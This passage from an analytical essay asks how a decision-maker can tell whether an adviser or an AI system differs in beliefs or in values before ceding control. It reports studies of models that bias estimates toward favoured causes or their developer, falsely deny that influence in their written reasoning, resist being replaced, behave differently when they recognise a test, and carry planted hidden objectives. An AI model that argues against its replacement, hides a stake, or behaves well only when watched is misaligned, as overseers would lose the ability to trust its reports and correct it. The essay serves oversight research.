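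Ben expects the survey to say 19, which would move Ada's estimate from 15 to 17. Che and Kartik call this the *persuasion* motive. Ada expects the survey to say 15, so she doesn't expect her estimate to change. Neither is irrational, because the rule about predictable changes applies only to one's own beliefs.

A Ben who agrees that 15 is the best guess, but always wants to spend 2 million more than is right by Ada's values, has no such motive. He doesn't expect the survey to bring Ada any closer to what he wants. The table shows each man's expected loss, by his own beliefs and values, if everyone sees the survey and Ada decides:

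| | Without the survey | With the survey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Ada about everything | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ben wants 2 million more | 13 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Ben expects 4 million more | 25 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Both differences | 45 | 20.5 | 24.5 |

A difference of belief adds 12 to the gain from public evidence, while a difference of values alone adds nothing, however large it is. Che and Kartik draw the same distinction between opinions and preferences. So if Ben spends his own weekends collecting data, Ada can infer that he probably believes what he says about the plan.

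But his effort doesn't show that he shares her values, as the bottom row makes clear. Che and Kartik call this man a *zealot*. He wants to spend more than Ada would and believes the facts will support spending more, so the survey is worth most to him. His opposite, the *sceptic*, has a bias that he doesn't expect the facts to support. Suppose Ben wants to overspend by 6 million but privately thinks the right amount is 11. The survey would then raise his expected loss from 13 to 20.5, so he would prefer that nobody carried it out. In this model, a Ben who differed only in belief would never object to a free public survey.

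Like Ilinov and colleagues, Che and Kartik find that an adviser with a slightly different opinion can be more useful than one who agrees completely. In their model, though, a slight difference in preferences doesn't reliably have this benefit.

### Why an ally hides some of it

Ben may see the survey before Ada does. Che and Kartik assume the adviser can't forge evidence but can claim to have found nothing. Suppose half of these surveys produce no usable result. Then if Ben says he found nothing, Ada can't be sure whether he is hiding a result.

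If the survey result is 10 million and Ben shows it to her, she will spend 12.5 million, but he now thinks the right amount is 14.5 million. In equilibrium, where each correctly anticipates the other, she spends about 14.5 million when he claims to have no result, so he hides it. He hides any result between about 5.9 and 13.9 million. A result below 5.9 million changes his own mind so much that he would rather show her.

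Ada spends 14.5 million rather than 15 million when Ben reports nothing, because she suspects that he may be hiding a low figure. Che and Kartik call this the *prejudicial effect*. It gives Ben another reason to look for evidence, since only a result he can show will remove her suspicion. A Ben who always wants 2 million more has the same reason, so the difference in effort between the two possible Bens is less clear when the investigation is private.

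The Ben who hides the survey has exactly the same values as Ada. After the survey he wants 2 million more than she does because he still gives some weight to his original guess. The Ben whose values differ also wants 2 million more, and if Ada thinks both versions of Ben are equally likely to have a result, he will hide exactly the same results. Selective disclosure therefore can't prove that Ben's values differ from Ada's.

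More accurate evidence can distinguish the two Bens. If the survey's error had a standard deviation of 1, the Ben who differs from Ada only in belief would want just 0.4 million more than she does after seeing it. With a perfect survey, he would want the same amount as Ada and hide nothing. The Ben whose values differ would still want 2 million more and would still have a reason to hide some results.

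### Hiding decisive evidence

In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) explain why someone who differs from the decision-maker only in belief should reveal everything when decisive evidence is available at once. His best possible outcome is to know the truth and make the choice himself. Revealing the truth gives him the same result, because the decision-maker also becomes certain of it and chooses as he would have.

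Some patterns of disclosure therefore can't come from a belief difference alone. Suppose the foundation considers a third plan that would certainly do 60 units of good nearby, but might also do 30 units of harm far away. Ada thinks the harm is as likely as not, so she values the plan at 45 and prefers it to the safe plan's 40. Ben then receives a study that establishes whether the harm will happen. If it will, the plan is worth only 30 by Ada's values. Belief-only Ben hands the study over, however confident he was before, because he now wants the safe plan too. Value-different Ben still values the plan at 60, so he has a reason to hide the study.

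Suppose, using invented rates, that 40% of people with different values would bury such a study, and that 5% of allies would too, perhaps because they had promised its author to keep it private. If Ada found that Ben had buried the study, her probability of a value difference would rise from 20% to 67%, while finding that he had shared it would lower that probability only to about 14%. She also has to learn what he knew and when, which probably means asking the people who sent him the study.

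The choice of which plan to test matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Ada would learn nothing about Ben's values from a decisive test of the original risky plan. Even if he gives no weight to distant harm, a failed plan is worth 0 to him and the safe one 40, so he would want to avoid certain failure as much as she does. She needs evidence about something that she cares about and he might not.

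Most evidence is inconclusive and arrives over time. Escudé and Sinander study an adviser who can only produce public evidence gradually. In their main example, a risky action is worth 3 to both people if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. The action costs the adviser 1 and the decision-maker 2, so the adviser favors acting once the probability of good conditions is above 1/3, while the decision-maker waits until it reaches 2/3.

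Both might begin with a probability of 1/2, for example, and the adviser starts producing evidence. The decision-maker acts once the probability reaches 2/3. The adviser then expects a payoff of 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 for as long as the decision-maker keeps acting. More evidence might raise that to 2, but it might also make the decision-maker stop acting. The adviser keeps producing evidence until everyone knows the truth if it accumulates quickly, but stops at 2/3 if it accumulates slowly.

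Escudé and Sinander then remove the value difference. Both people now have a cost of 1, so both want to act when their belief is above 1/3, but the adviser starts at 1/2 and the decision-maker at 1/5. The decision-maker's belief reaches 1/3 just when the adviser's reaches 2/3, and the adviser behaves exactly as before. Someone who saw only the flow of evidence could not tell whether the two people differed in their costs or in their beliefs. In both versions, fast evidence leads the adviser to reveal everything, so full disclosure doesn't prove that they share values either.

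They prove that whenever two people with the same preferences start with different beliefs, and at least two actions are worth considering, the adviser will stop short of full information if evidence comes slowly enough.

Suppose Ben runs a pilot of the risky plan and sends Ada a report each month. The reports raise her confidence in the plan from 0.5 to 0.6, where she is just willing to back it. If Ben differs from her only in belief, the same reports raise his confidence from 0.8 to about 0.86. One bad month would send Ada back to the safe plan while Ben still firmly preferred the risky one, so he may declare the pilot finished. To Ada, he would seem to be stopping because the results so far favor his plan, but a sincere ally could do the same. He would not have this excuse if the pilot were due to produce a conclusive answer next week.

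Escudé and Sinander think conflicts based only on belief are common. Their example is climate policy, where people usually argue about how much the planet will warm and seldom about what to do in a given scenario. But people hiding a difference of values would argue about warming too.

### Naming the evidence in advance

Before the next report arrives, Ada can ask Ben what result would make him give up the risky plan. If he answers beforehand, he can't decide afterwards that a bad result didn't count.

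Ada learns little from Ben's willingness to answer, since he could name some evidence under either set of values. The amount of evidence he asks for is also misleading, because stubbornness can come from honest confidence. Ada can express the strength of a bad report as how many times more likely the report is if the plan would fail than if it would work. The table shows how strong a report each version of Ben would need, including one who ignores the distant harm and has sincerely talked himself into a probability of 0.8.

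| | Probability of success now | Gives up the plan below | Strength of bad report needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Value-different Ben | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Self-deceived Ben | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 |

Ben, whose values differ, gives up first, although he cares least about the consequences of failure. He never had much confidence in the plan, so a slightly discouraging report is enough to change his mind.

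Ada learns more by asking Ben for both a probability and a choice. Suppose she describes a bad report of strength 2. Belief-only Ben says it would take him down to 0.67 and he would keep the plan. Value-different Ben, if he has been claiming 0.8, would also have to say 0.67, but he would really be at 0.33 and would want to drop the plan. If he says he would drop it, his choice doesn't fit the probability he claims. A report of strength 4 would expose self-deceived Ben, because it would take him to 0.5, inside the diagnostic range, and he would still keep the plan.

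If Ben has different values, he can avoid the contradiction by working out what an ally would say, as he could with any conditional choice. But when a real report arrives, he has to act on that answer or explain why he didn't. Acting on it may mean backing a plan he no longer wants.

### Wanting control

In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen points out that people who openly hold different priors each value control because each expects to make better decisions than the other. This gives Ada a reason to discount Ben's eagerness to take over, which she may feel is itself a bad sign.

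Ben should be more eager to take control if he differs from Ada only in belief than if he differs in values. In the first case, he thinks the risky plan is worth 70, so taking the decision away from Ada is worth 30 to him. In the second, the plan is worth 50 to him and taking the decision is worth only 10. Asking for control would be better evidence of a value difference if Ben admitted he had little confidence in the plan.

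Ada can learn more by offering Ben a test of the risky plan instead of control. Suppose the test is free, decisive, and finished before anyone has to choose, and that Ada would wait for the result and then decide. If Ben differs from her only in belief, he would expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 from this offer, compared with 70 from taking control now and choosing without the test. If he differs in values, he would expect 70 instead of 50. In both cases he should accept the test, and once he has it, he gains nothing more by controlling this choice. If he still insists on control, he may doubt that Ada will act on the result, or he may want control for some other purpose.

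Ceding control would also make Ben look less hard for evidence, even if his diligence was the reason Ada ceded it. If he decided the vaccination budget himself, he would no longer have to persuade anyone, so the survey would be worth only 4.5 to him instead of 16.5. If he differed from Ada only in values, the survey would be worth 4.5 to him whether or not he controlled the budget.

This goes against an influential view, from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), that giving people authority makes them work harder to inform themselves. Che and Kartik attribute the conflict to what happens when nobody learns anything. Aghion and Tirole assume that everyone then agrees to do nothing, so authority makes no difference. In Che and Kartik's model, an uninformed Ben with control spends the 19 million he already wanted to spend, so he has less to fear from staying uninformed. Che and Kartik find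 that when both sides can investigate and everyone sees the results, the decision-maker should never cede control to someone with a different opinion. They don't claim this for every case in which results are private, and Dessein's argument for ceding control concerned an expert who already had the information.

### What each Ben would do

The table assumes that both men reason well and follow their own interests, and that value-different Ben ignores distant harm.

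| Behaviour | Belief-only Ben | Value-different Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes a decisive test | Yes, on any question that affects the choice | Yes for the risky plan, but not for a test that could reveal only distant harm |
| Names in advance what would change his mind | Yes, and his choices fit his stated probabilities | He can, but if he has exaggerated his confidence, his choices won't fit unless he copies an ally's answers |
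| Withholds data | Sometimes, if the data are inconclusive and go against him | Sometimes, including conclusive evidence of distant harm |
| Seeks control | Yes, and control of this choice is worth 30 to him | Yes, though it is worth only 10 to him |
| Updates only one way | Not on average, though he may move up many times before a large fall | The same in private, but he may report only the movements that help his case |

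## What an AI system's divergent estimates can show about its objectives

Suppose a developer proposes that its AI system, rather than Ben, should run the foundation permanently. Ada asks the system how likely the foundation is to waste at least half its money over the next ten years if people stay in charge. The system puts the chance at 30%, and Ada puts it at 10%. If the system is right, she has a good reason to step aside. But she should also expect a high estimate if the system has an objective that more control would help it achieve.

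Ada has weaker grounds than she had with Ben for assuming that the system wants roughly what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't supply this kind of assumption. Her position is better in other ways, because she can question the system thousands of times, and researchers can build systems with known hidden behaviours to test whether her methods detect them.

### Why the estimates might differ

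The system may know more than Ada does. It may have learned from evaluations of thousands of charities, including many that failed in ways she has never heard of. In that case, they differ in their beliefs.

An AI system's estimates may also diverge because it learned from skewed text. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared language models' predictions with polls from the 2024 American presidential election. Many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating at 60–80% or more when the polls were almost evenly split. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. The paper suggests that the models may have had different amounts of information about the two candidates, so the errors may not reflect a political lean.

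The wording of a question also affects a model's estimates. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. For 14 models they added up to more, by 4 to 17 points on average, and for two of Anthropic's Claude models they fell short by 5 and 8 points.

Cho and Koshiyama call an excess "optimism" and a shortfall "pessimism", but their score treats success and failure identically. A model that exaggerates the chance of whichever outcome the question names gets a positive score, while one that always gives success 70% and failure 30% when the odds are even gets zero. The result is better evidence of a wording effect than of optimism. For example, Ada's system might give waste a 30% chance, then say 80% when she asks about avoiding waste.

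They also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the scores of all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised the scores of all four of Meta's Llama models. A developer could easily shift a system's estimates this way without intending to.

The system's estimate may also diverge because the system is being agreeable. Developers often train models on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers they like. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's answers to a political questionnaire may partly reflect its inference about who is asking. If Ada sounds tired of running a foundation, the system may give her reasons to stop.

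Finally, the estimate may serve an objective. This can happen without deliberate lying, just as Ben could talk himself into a probability of 0.8.

### The matched-question test

Ada will never learn whether the 30% was right if she cedes control, because she won't see what people would have done. But she can check the system's forecasts on questions that have already resolved. If an objective is distorting its estimates, its errors should lean towards answers that favour its own autonomy or aims, and similar questions without such a stake should show no such lean. She could test this as follows:

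1. *Collect questions with a stake.* One might ask whether a programme run by people would miss its target, when a miss would put the system in charge of it.
2. *Match each with a question without one.* This could be about a similar programme that the system could never take over.
3. *Balance the wording.* Half the questions ask whether the programme will miss its target and half whether it will meet it.
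4. *Record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.* Otherwise the system may have learned the answers in training.
5. *Compare the leans.* The lean is the average probability the system gave to a miss, minus the share of programmes that did miss.

Suppose there are 100 questions with a stake, all with nearly even odds. The system gives the answer that favours it an average probability of 56%, and that answer comes true 44 times, so the lean is 12 points. An honest forecaster would also be off by a few points through luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

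$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$

or 5 points. The lean is therefore 2.4 standard errors. An unbiased forecaster would show one at least that large, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time.

But Ada also has to allow for luck in the matched questions. If 100 of those show a lean of 2 points, the difference between the sets is 10 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The difference is then only 1.4 standard errors from zero. She would need 200 questions in each set to get the standard error of the difference down to 5 points.

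The questions also have to be fairly independent. If her 100 questions came in 25 groups of four, and the questions within each group always turned out the same way, the standard error for that set would be 10 points. If she looked for 20 unrelated kinds of lean, there would be a 28% chance that at least one reached 2.4 standard errors by luck.

Comparing matched cases can completely change how a model's apparent lean is interpreted. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine models. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals. They would have seemed progressive from their votes on conservative proposals alone, but they rejected progressive proposals at a similar rate. Barmettler therefore attributes the votes to an aversion to change.

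*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) compared models' estimates with real records, though it concerned AI in general and not a system's own control. The researchers asked 11 models to estimate the salaries of 2,004 jobs in American government files. Half were AI jobs, and the rest were other jobs matched on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11% and the others by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimate by 10%, although the matched AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models showed a bias in favor of AI jobs.

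Trabelsi and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may have learned from enthusiastic writing about AI, or their developers may have rewarded answers that sounded ambitious. Neither explanation requires the models to have an objective that high salary estimates would advance. A system that had learned the same enthusiasm could fail Ada's test without having control as an objective.

She can guard against this by adding questions about AI systems from other companies, and by changing who would benefit from each answer. If the system just has better information, its errors should be smaller than hers and show no lean. The other explanations predict different patterns:

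| Explanation | Where the lean would appear |
|---|---|
| Skewed training data | Questions about AI or human decision-makers, whoever would gain control |
| Wording | Whichever outcome the question names |
| Agreeableness | Whichever answer Ada seems to want |
| An objective that control would serve | Questions whose answers affect the system's own control |

A lean that appeared only when the system would gain control, and reversed when Ada reversed the stake, would be strong evidence that the stake affects the system's estimates. It wouldn't prove that the system's values differ from hers. A system that shared Ada's values but expected to decide better than she does might exaggerate for the same reason that a well-meaning Ben might hide an inconclusive survey. Either way, Ada would know not to trust its estimates, which is a good reason to keep control.

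Ada would learn less from finding no lean than from finding one. A system with a hidden objective could forecast honestly whenever someone was going to check, and exaggerate only about things nobody will observe, such as the harm from keeping people in charge. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30% of systems with different values would show a clear lean, and 6% of systems with shared values would too, perhaps because of their training data. If Ada started with a 20% probability of a value difference, finding a lean would raise it to about 56%, but finding none would lower it only to about 16%.

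Nobody seems to have published a study that scores resolved forecasts by whether the answer favours an AI system's autonomy. In the closest experiments, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and change only what depends on the answer. They don't have to wait for outcomes, and the model has the same knowledge each time, so better information can't explain a difference between its answers.

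### Estimates that follow the stakes

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the person asking had made a bet, and that the money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Other versions swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would send the money to the good cause half the time.

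Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side of the threshold that favored the good cause about 90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time, the smallest lean among the leading models. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million spots favored the good cause. In its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, repeatedly describing its figure as honest.

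A second experiment was closer to Ada's problem. A user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini was slightly less favourable to Google. Some models may have thought the question was about the company's own prospects. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a version that asked whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models and mentioned Anthropic only as a tag in a quoted post.

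It's harder to say what these models value. In most of the experiments, Betley and colleagues infer the values from the biased answers themselves, so the identification problem returns. A model might lean towards the good cause because it favours good causes or because it is trying to please someone who does. To test the second explanation, they changed the bet so that the estimate decided only whether the person asking or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models' estimates still favoured the person asking, though less strongly than before, which suggests that trying to please that person explains part of the result.

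The experiments also can't rank models fairly, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude first, so they were more likely to find Claude's biases. A model that shows no bias towards its maker may have no preference for its maker, or may be good at keeping that preference out of its answers.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. A consistent judge might favour the upgrade both times or reject it both times. The researchers counted how often a model rejected the upgrade when cast as the current system but recommended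 it when cast as the replacement.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often cited switching costs that were not in the scenario when they played the system in use, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. When the researchers had models judge the scenarios as outsiders, they often kept the old system too if the improvement was small, so some reluctance to upgrade was reasonable. But the models with the highest rates kept resisting as the system in use when the improvement was large enough that they switched as outsiders.

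These results don't show that the models want to survive, because the prompt assigned each model a role, and a model may write what it expects a character in that role to argue. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures choices, not motives. A low rate isn't always reassuring either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether real competitors should replace it, it accepted the replacement in 51–100% of trials, including some where the competitor had worse test results. Perhaps it was deferring to any challenger instead of weighing the evidence.

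Inconsistent answers were most common when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, where the choice was most open to argument. Betley and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities. It strongly favoured activities it had rated highly. Giving it a clock reading to use as a source of random numbers reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because the model often decided how to interpret the number after seeing it. A simulated coin removed most of the bias.

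This is a problem for the matched-question test, because Ada can score only questions with clear answers, and a system's objectives may influence its answers to those less than its answer to a vague question, such as how much harm people will do if they stay in charge. She could reduce the vagueness by making the system state its method before it sees the data, including which past failures it will count and how much weight it will give them.

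### Written reasoning and recognised tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ada might hope to find the influence of an objective there. Betley and colleagues estimated how often that would fail. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, where 50 would without the bet. If the bet influenced a share *s* of the answers and sent all of those to the good side, while the rest split evenly, then

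$s + 0.5(1-s) = 0.9$

so *s* is 0.8, and the bet influenced about 80 answers. Suppose that in 60 of the 90 favourable cases the written reasoning states that the estimate ignores the bet. Even if the other 30 were all influenced, at least 50 of the 80 influenced answers must have come with a false denial.

By this method, false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models. Gemini and some Qwen models were more open. One Qwen model wrote that it should aim for a number above the threshold to support the good cause. For Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers could also read the raw reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The model almost never acknowledged the bet's influence in that reasoning, and the influence was acknowledged more often in the summaries.

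Betley and colleagues say a model that falsely denies an influence may be unaware of it or may be lying about it, so the denial doesn't prove deceit. Self-deceived Ben and lying Ben differ in a similar way, and Ada can't tell which explanation is true by rereading the reasoning.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of a Qwen model that they were being evaluated. The rate of self-serving reversals fell from 33% to 20% in the version that reasons at length, but stayed near 77% in the version that answers directly. The drop is weak evidence because the 33% varied by about 15 points from run to run. Betley and colleagues also found that a note announcing an evaluation reduced the influence of the bet on average.

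According to Betley and colleagues, Anthropic's recent reports on its models find them highly honest overall, except when a model is aware that it is being evaluated or of how its answer will be graded. Yet the same models showed undisclosed bias in most of Betley and colleagues' experiments. Ada should therefore prefer forecasts that the system made during ordinary work, before anyone thought of using them as a test. Even those could mislead her if the system always behaves as though someone might check.

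### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors can search for a hidden objective directly instead of waiting for it to show up in forecasts. It is hard to know whether an audit works, because a clean result might mean that the system has no hidden objective or that the auditors missed it. Nobody can find out how often a method misses hidden motives in people, because nobody knows for certain which people have them, but researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in an AI system and see who finds it.

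*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It uses two methods of planting the behaviours and two levels of adversarial training, which makes a model harder to expose. It also introduces an AI investigator that holds long conversations with a model, uses auditing tools and guesses what the model is hiding. By changing the investigator's tools, the researchers could measure how much each one helped.

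The investigator succeeded most often with tools that work only through a model's inputs and outputs, especially those that use other software to generate probing questions. The study also found that a tool could produce accurate clues that the investigator failed to use. Ada therefore needs evidence about the whole audit, including whoever interprets the results, and not just about the tool.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a behaviour much like the one she is worried about, in which an assistant argues against plans to replace it by citing transition risks, wasted investment or its unique abilities. The paper's prompts describe this behaviour and stop just before explaining it. One, a fictional bug report about an assistant that invents practical objections to going offline, ends where the team is about to give the cause.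 Prompts like these need careful controls, because a model without the behaviour could also complete the story plausibly.

Suppose an audit finds 80% of planted objectives and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound systems. A clean result would be 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a system that shares Ada's values as from one that doesn't. It would lower her probability of a value difference from 20% to about 5%, which is still well above the 1% limit for permanent control. These figures are invented, and real detection rates might not carry over to Ada's system. An objective that emerged by accident during training could be harder to find than one that researchers planted, especially if nobody thought to look for it.

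### Which tests on people carry over

Money bets don't carry over simply to an AI system. A hundred dollars is useful to the system only if it serves the system's objective, and then its value depends on the objective Ada is trying to discover. Developers can instead use a scoring rule in training to reward the system for accurate probabilities. But they can score only questions whose answers become known, so this can't guarantee an honest answer about what would have happened if people had stayed in charge.

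Conditional choices also work well on an AI system, because Ada can put each question to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others, whereas Ben would have noticed the pattern by the fifth question. She could give each of a thousand copies a different probability from the diagnostic range. Together, their answers would show where the system switches plans, and no copy could tell from its one question what she was measuring.

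Identical copies of a system don't provide independent evidence, because they have the same objective and may all work out the same false answer. Their agreement shows only that the system is consistent.

A second opinion from another company's system may add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typical of human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models removes only about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent ones. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points, which is another reason for Ada to balance the wording of her questions.

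She can still watch how the system responds to evidence, and can show different evidence to different copies. But current models often update incorrectly on evidence, even when they have nothing to gain by it. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models sets of evidence that pointed increasingly in one direction, and the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 27–47% of cases. So a system that fails to lower its estimate after good news about human management may just be bad at updating.

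The most distinctive new option is to look inside the system. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) tried to separate differences in ability from differences in preference between two simulated drivers. Both had to merge into a lane with a car already in it. Training emphasised safety for one driver and speed for the other, so the first might merge behind the car and the second in front of it.

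The researchers could read each driver's internal estimate of the value of every action. They found moments when the two chose different actions, let each continue for a fixed number of steps, and counted the disagreement as one of preference if it met three conditions:

- Both drivers strongly favoured their own choice.
- Both gave the starting situation a similar value.
- Each gave a similar value to the situation it ended up in.

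If one driver ended up much less satisfied than the other, the researchers put the disagreement down to lower ability.

This comes close to the distinction Ada needs, but it can't separate beliefs from values because the internal figures are expected values, which combine the two. Belief-only Ben and his twin would have identical figures in their heads, so someone who read them still couldn't tell the two men apart. A driver that underestimated the risk of a crash might also assign a high expected value to a dangerous position. To help Ada, an inspection would have to find the system's probabilities separately from the value it gives to outcomes, and show that the system uses those probabilities to make decisions.

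### Ceding control to a system with different values

So far, Ada has treated a value difference as a reason to keep control. Bentham's Bulldog, a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought writing in a personal capacity, argues that people should be willing to cede control even to AI systems whose values come to differ from today's. On this view, the systems should reflect on moral arguments and change their aims when the arguments are good enough, because making them keep today's values would also preserve today's moral mistakes.

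Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct values, if there are any, and act on them. In the second, they follow a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after careful reflection. If half would judge outcomes by total welfare and the rest would split between two other theories, each theory would get a proportional share of the votes in an imagined parliament. In the third, which he expects if people keep control, nobody directs the future towards any moral goal. He guesses that the second future is worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second.

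Ada can put those guesses into her own rule. If people staying in charge is worth 1, a good handover 100, and a bad one 0, she would gain 99 by ceding to the right system and lose 1 by ceding to the wrong one. She should then cede even if she were 98% sure that the system was the wrong one. This conclusion depends on the guesses, for which the essay has no data, and on the assumption that a bad system would produce an empty future and not a terrible one. It also depends on the choice being now or never. If she could wait, she could test the system and still get most of the 99.

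Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems tested before they are given control. He asks for good judgement, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, a record of success with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and strong evidence that the system has no concealed aims. He also wants systems that sometimes hold moral views people don't. This last condition makes Ada's task harder, because a system with a bad objective could present it as a moral discovery.

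An AI system that openly disagrees with Ada about morality has no need to exaggerate the chance that people will waste the foundation's money. It can give her an accurate forecast and then argue that she is wrong about what matters. If its factual errors consistently favour its own control, she has reason to doubt that its unusual moral views came from honest reflection.

Knowing that a difference is honest does not settle whether Ada should accept it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you would want something after becoming wiser and more reflective, you already have a reason to bring it about. Someone who thinks values are partly personal could reply that a wiser Ada and a wiser machine might want different things. If value is fragile, even a small remaining difference would lead to a much worse outcome. For this case, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which present human values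 would govern the nearby part of space and the AI systems would use distant regions to create as much value as they could.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more guarded in his essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He rejects the idea that people should be happy for their AI successors whatever those successors choose to do. That idea treats AI systems like our children, but he thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and an automated company that spread through the universe maximising profit might create nothing of moral worth. He leaves open whether a future under AI systems with other values would have worth, because he thinks the answer depends on difficult questions about AI and morality that no analogy can settle.

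Even a fairly hopeful answer would barely change Ada's limit for permanent control. If a quarter of the 3,000 she feared losing survived, the highest probability of a value difference she could accept would rise from 1% to 1.3%.

A third view is that AI systems should accept human oversight for as long as nobody can verify their values. Ada will sometimes overrule a good decision by a system that shares her values, but if the system's values are bad, her power to overrule it could prevent a disaster. A system with good values should be able to follow this reasoning. It may be confident that its values are good, but flawed training could have left it sincerely mistaken about them, and a system with bad values could give Ada the same assurance.

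The argument is weaker if events move too fast for people to supervise, or if the people in charge are much worse than the system would be. Both are factual claims that an AI system seeking control would have a motive to exaggerate. On this view, Ada should take seriously a system's warning that keeping people in charge is dangerous, but she should never release the system from oversight on the strength of its own estimate. She would need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the system, such as the foundation's past losses or forecasts from people who would gain nothing from the handover.

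## Ceding control in stages while doubt remains

Ada will probably still be unsure of Ben, or an AI system, after she finishes testing. But she can cede as much control as her evidence supports, rather than all or none of it. To find out how much that is, she has to combine the results of her tests.

### Combining the tests

Suppose Ben passes three tests. He changes his conclusion when one of his cruxes turns out to be false, he chooses as an ally would throughout the diagnostic range, and his answers to proxy questions imply the belief he claims to have. These results have invented likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 2. If the tests are independent, Ada can multiply the ratios to get 12, and her odds of a value difference fall from 0.25 to 0.25/12, or about 0.021.

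That is still too high for permanent control, which requires odds below 0.01. But perhaps Ada can lend Ben control for a year, certain of getting it back, and lose at most 300 in that time. If the gain is still 30, the limit for the year is 30/300 = 0.1, and the odds are well below it.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if passing one test doesn't make someone with different values more likely to pass the next. That is doubtful here, because all three tests rely on what Ben says. Someone who can work out how an ally would answer one question can probably do the same for the others.

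For example, suppose that every ally passes all three tests, and that a third of people with different values also pass all three because they are good at concealing their values. The other two-thirds answer frankly. A quarter of them pass the first test, none pass the second, and a quarter pass the third. Each test still has the same ratio as before. On the first, all allies pass and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of people with different values pass, so the ratio is 2. But among people with different values, only the concealers pass all three, so the joint ratio is 1/(1/3) = 3, not 12.

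If everyone with different values could pass every test, the joint ratio would be 1, and the tests would have shown Ada nothing.

| Who passes the tests | Joint ratio | Odds of a value difference | One choice (limit 0.5) | One year (limit 0.1) | Permanent (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | 12 | 0.021 | Cede | Cede | Keep |
| A third of people with different values pass all three | 3 | 0.083 | Cede | Cede, narrowly | Keep |
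| Everyone with different values passes all three | 1 | 0.25 | Cede | Keep | Keep |

More questions of the same kind wouldn't help. If a share *c* of people with different values can pass any test based on their own answers, the joint ratio of these tests can't exceed 1/*c*, however many Ada uses. Permanent control requires a ratio of 25, so to reach it with these tests, Ada would have to believe that at most 4% of people with different values could conceal them that well.

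She would do better to look for evidence that a concealer couldn't have prepared, such as a colleague's account of whether Ben once shared a study that conclusively showed distant harm. If he did, the invented rates for burying such a study give a ratio of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. That would raise a joint ratio of 3 to about 4.8, as long as he wasn't already concealing his values at the time. Similarly, an audit of an AI system adds separate evidence to the extent that it doesn't depend on the system's own answers.

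### Good conduct while the stakes are low

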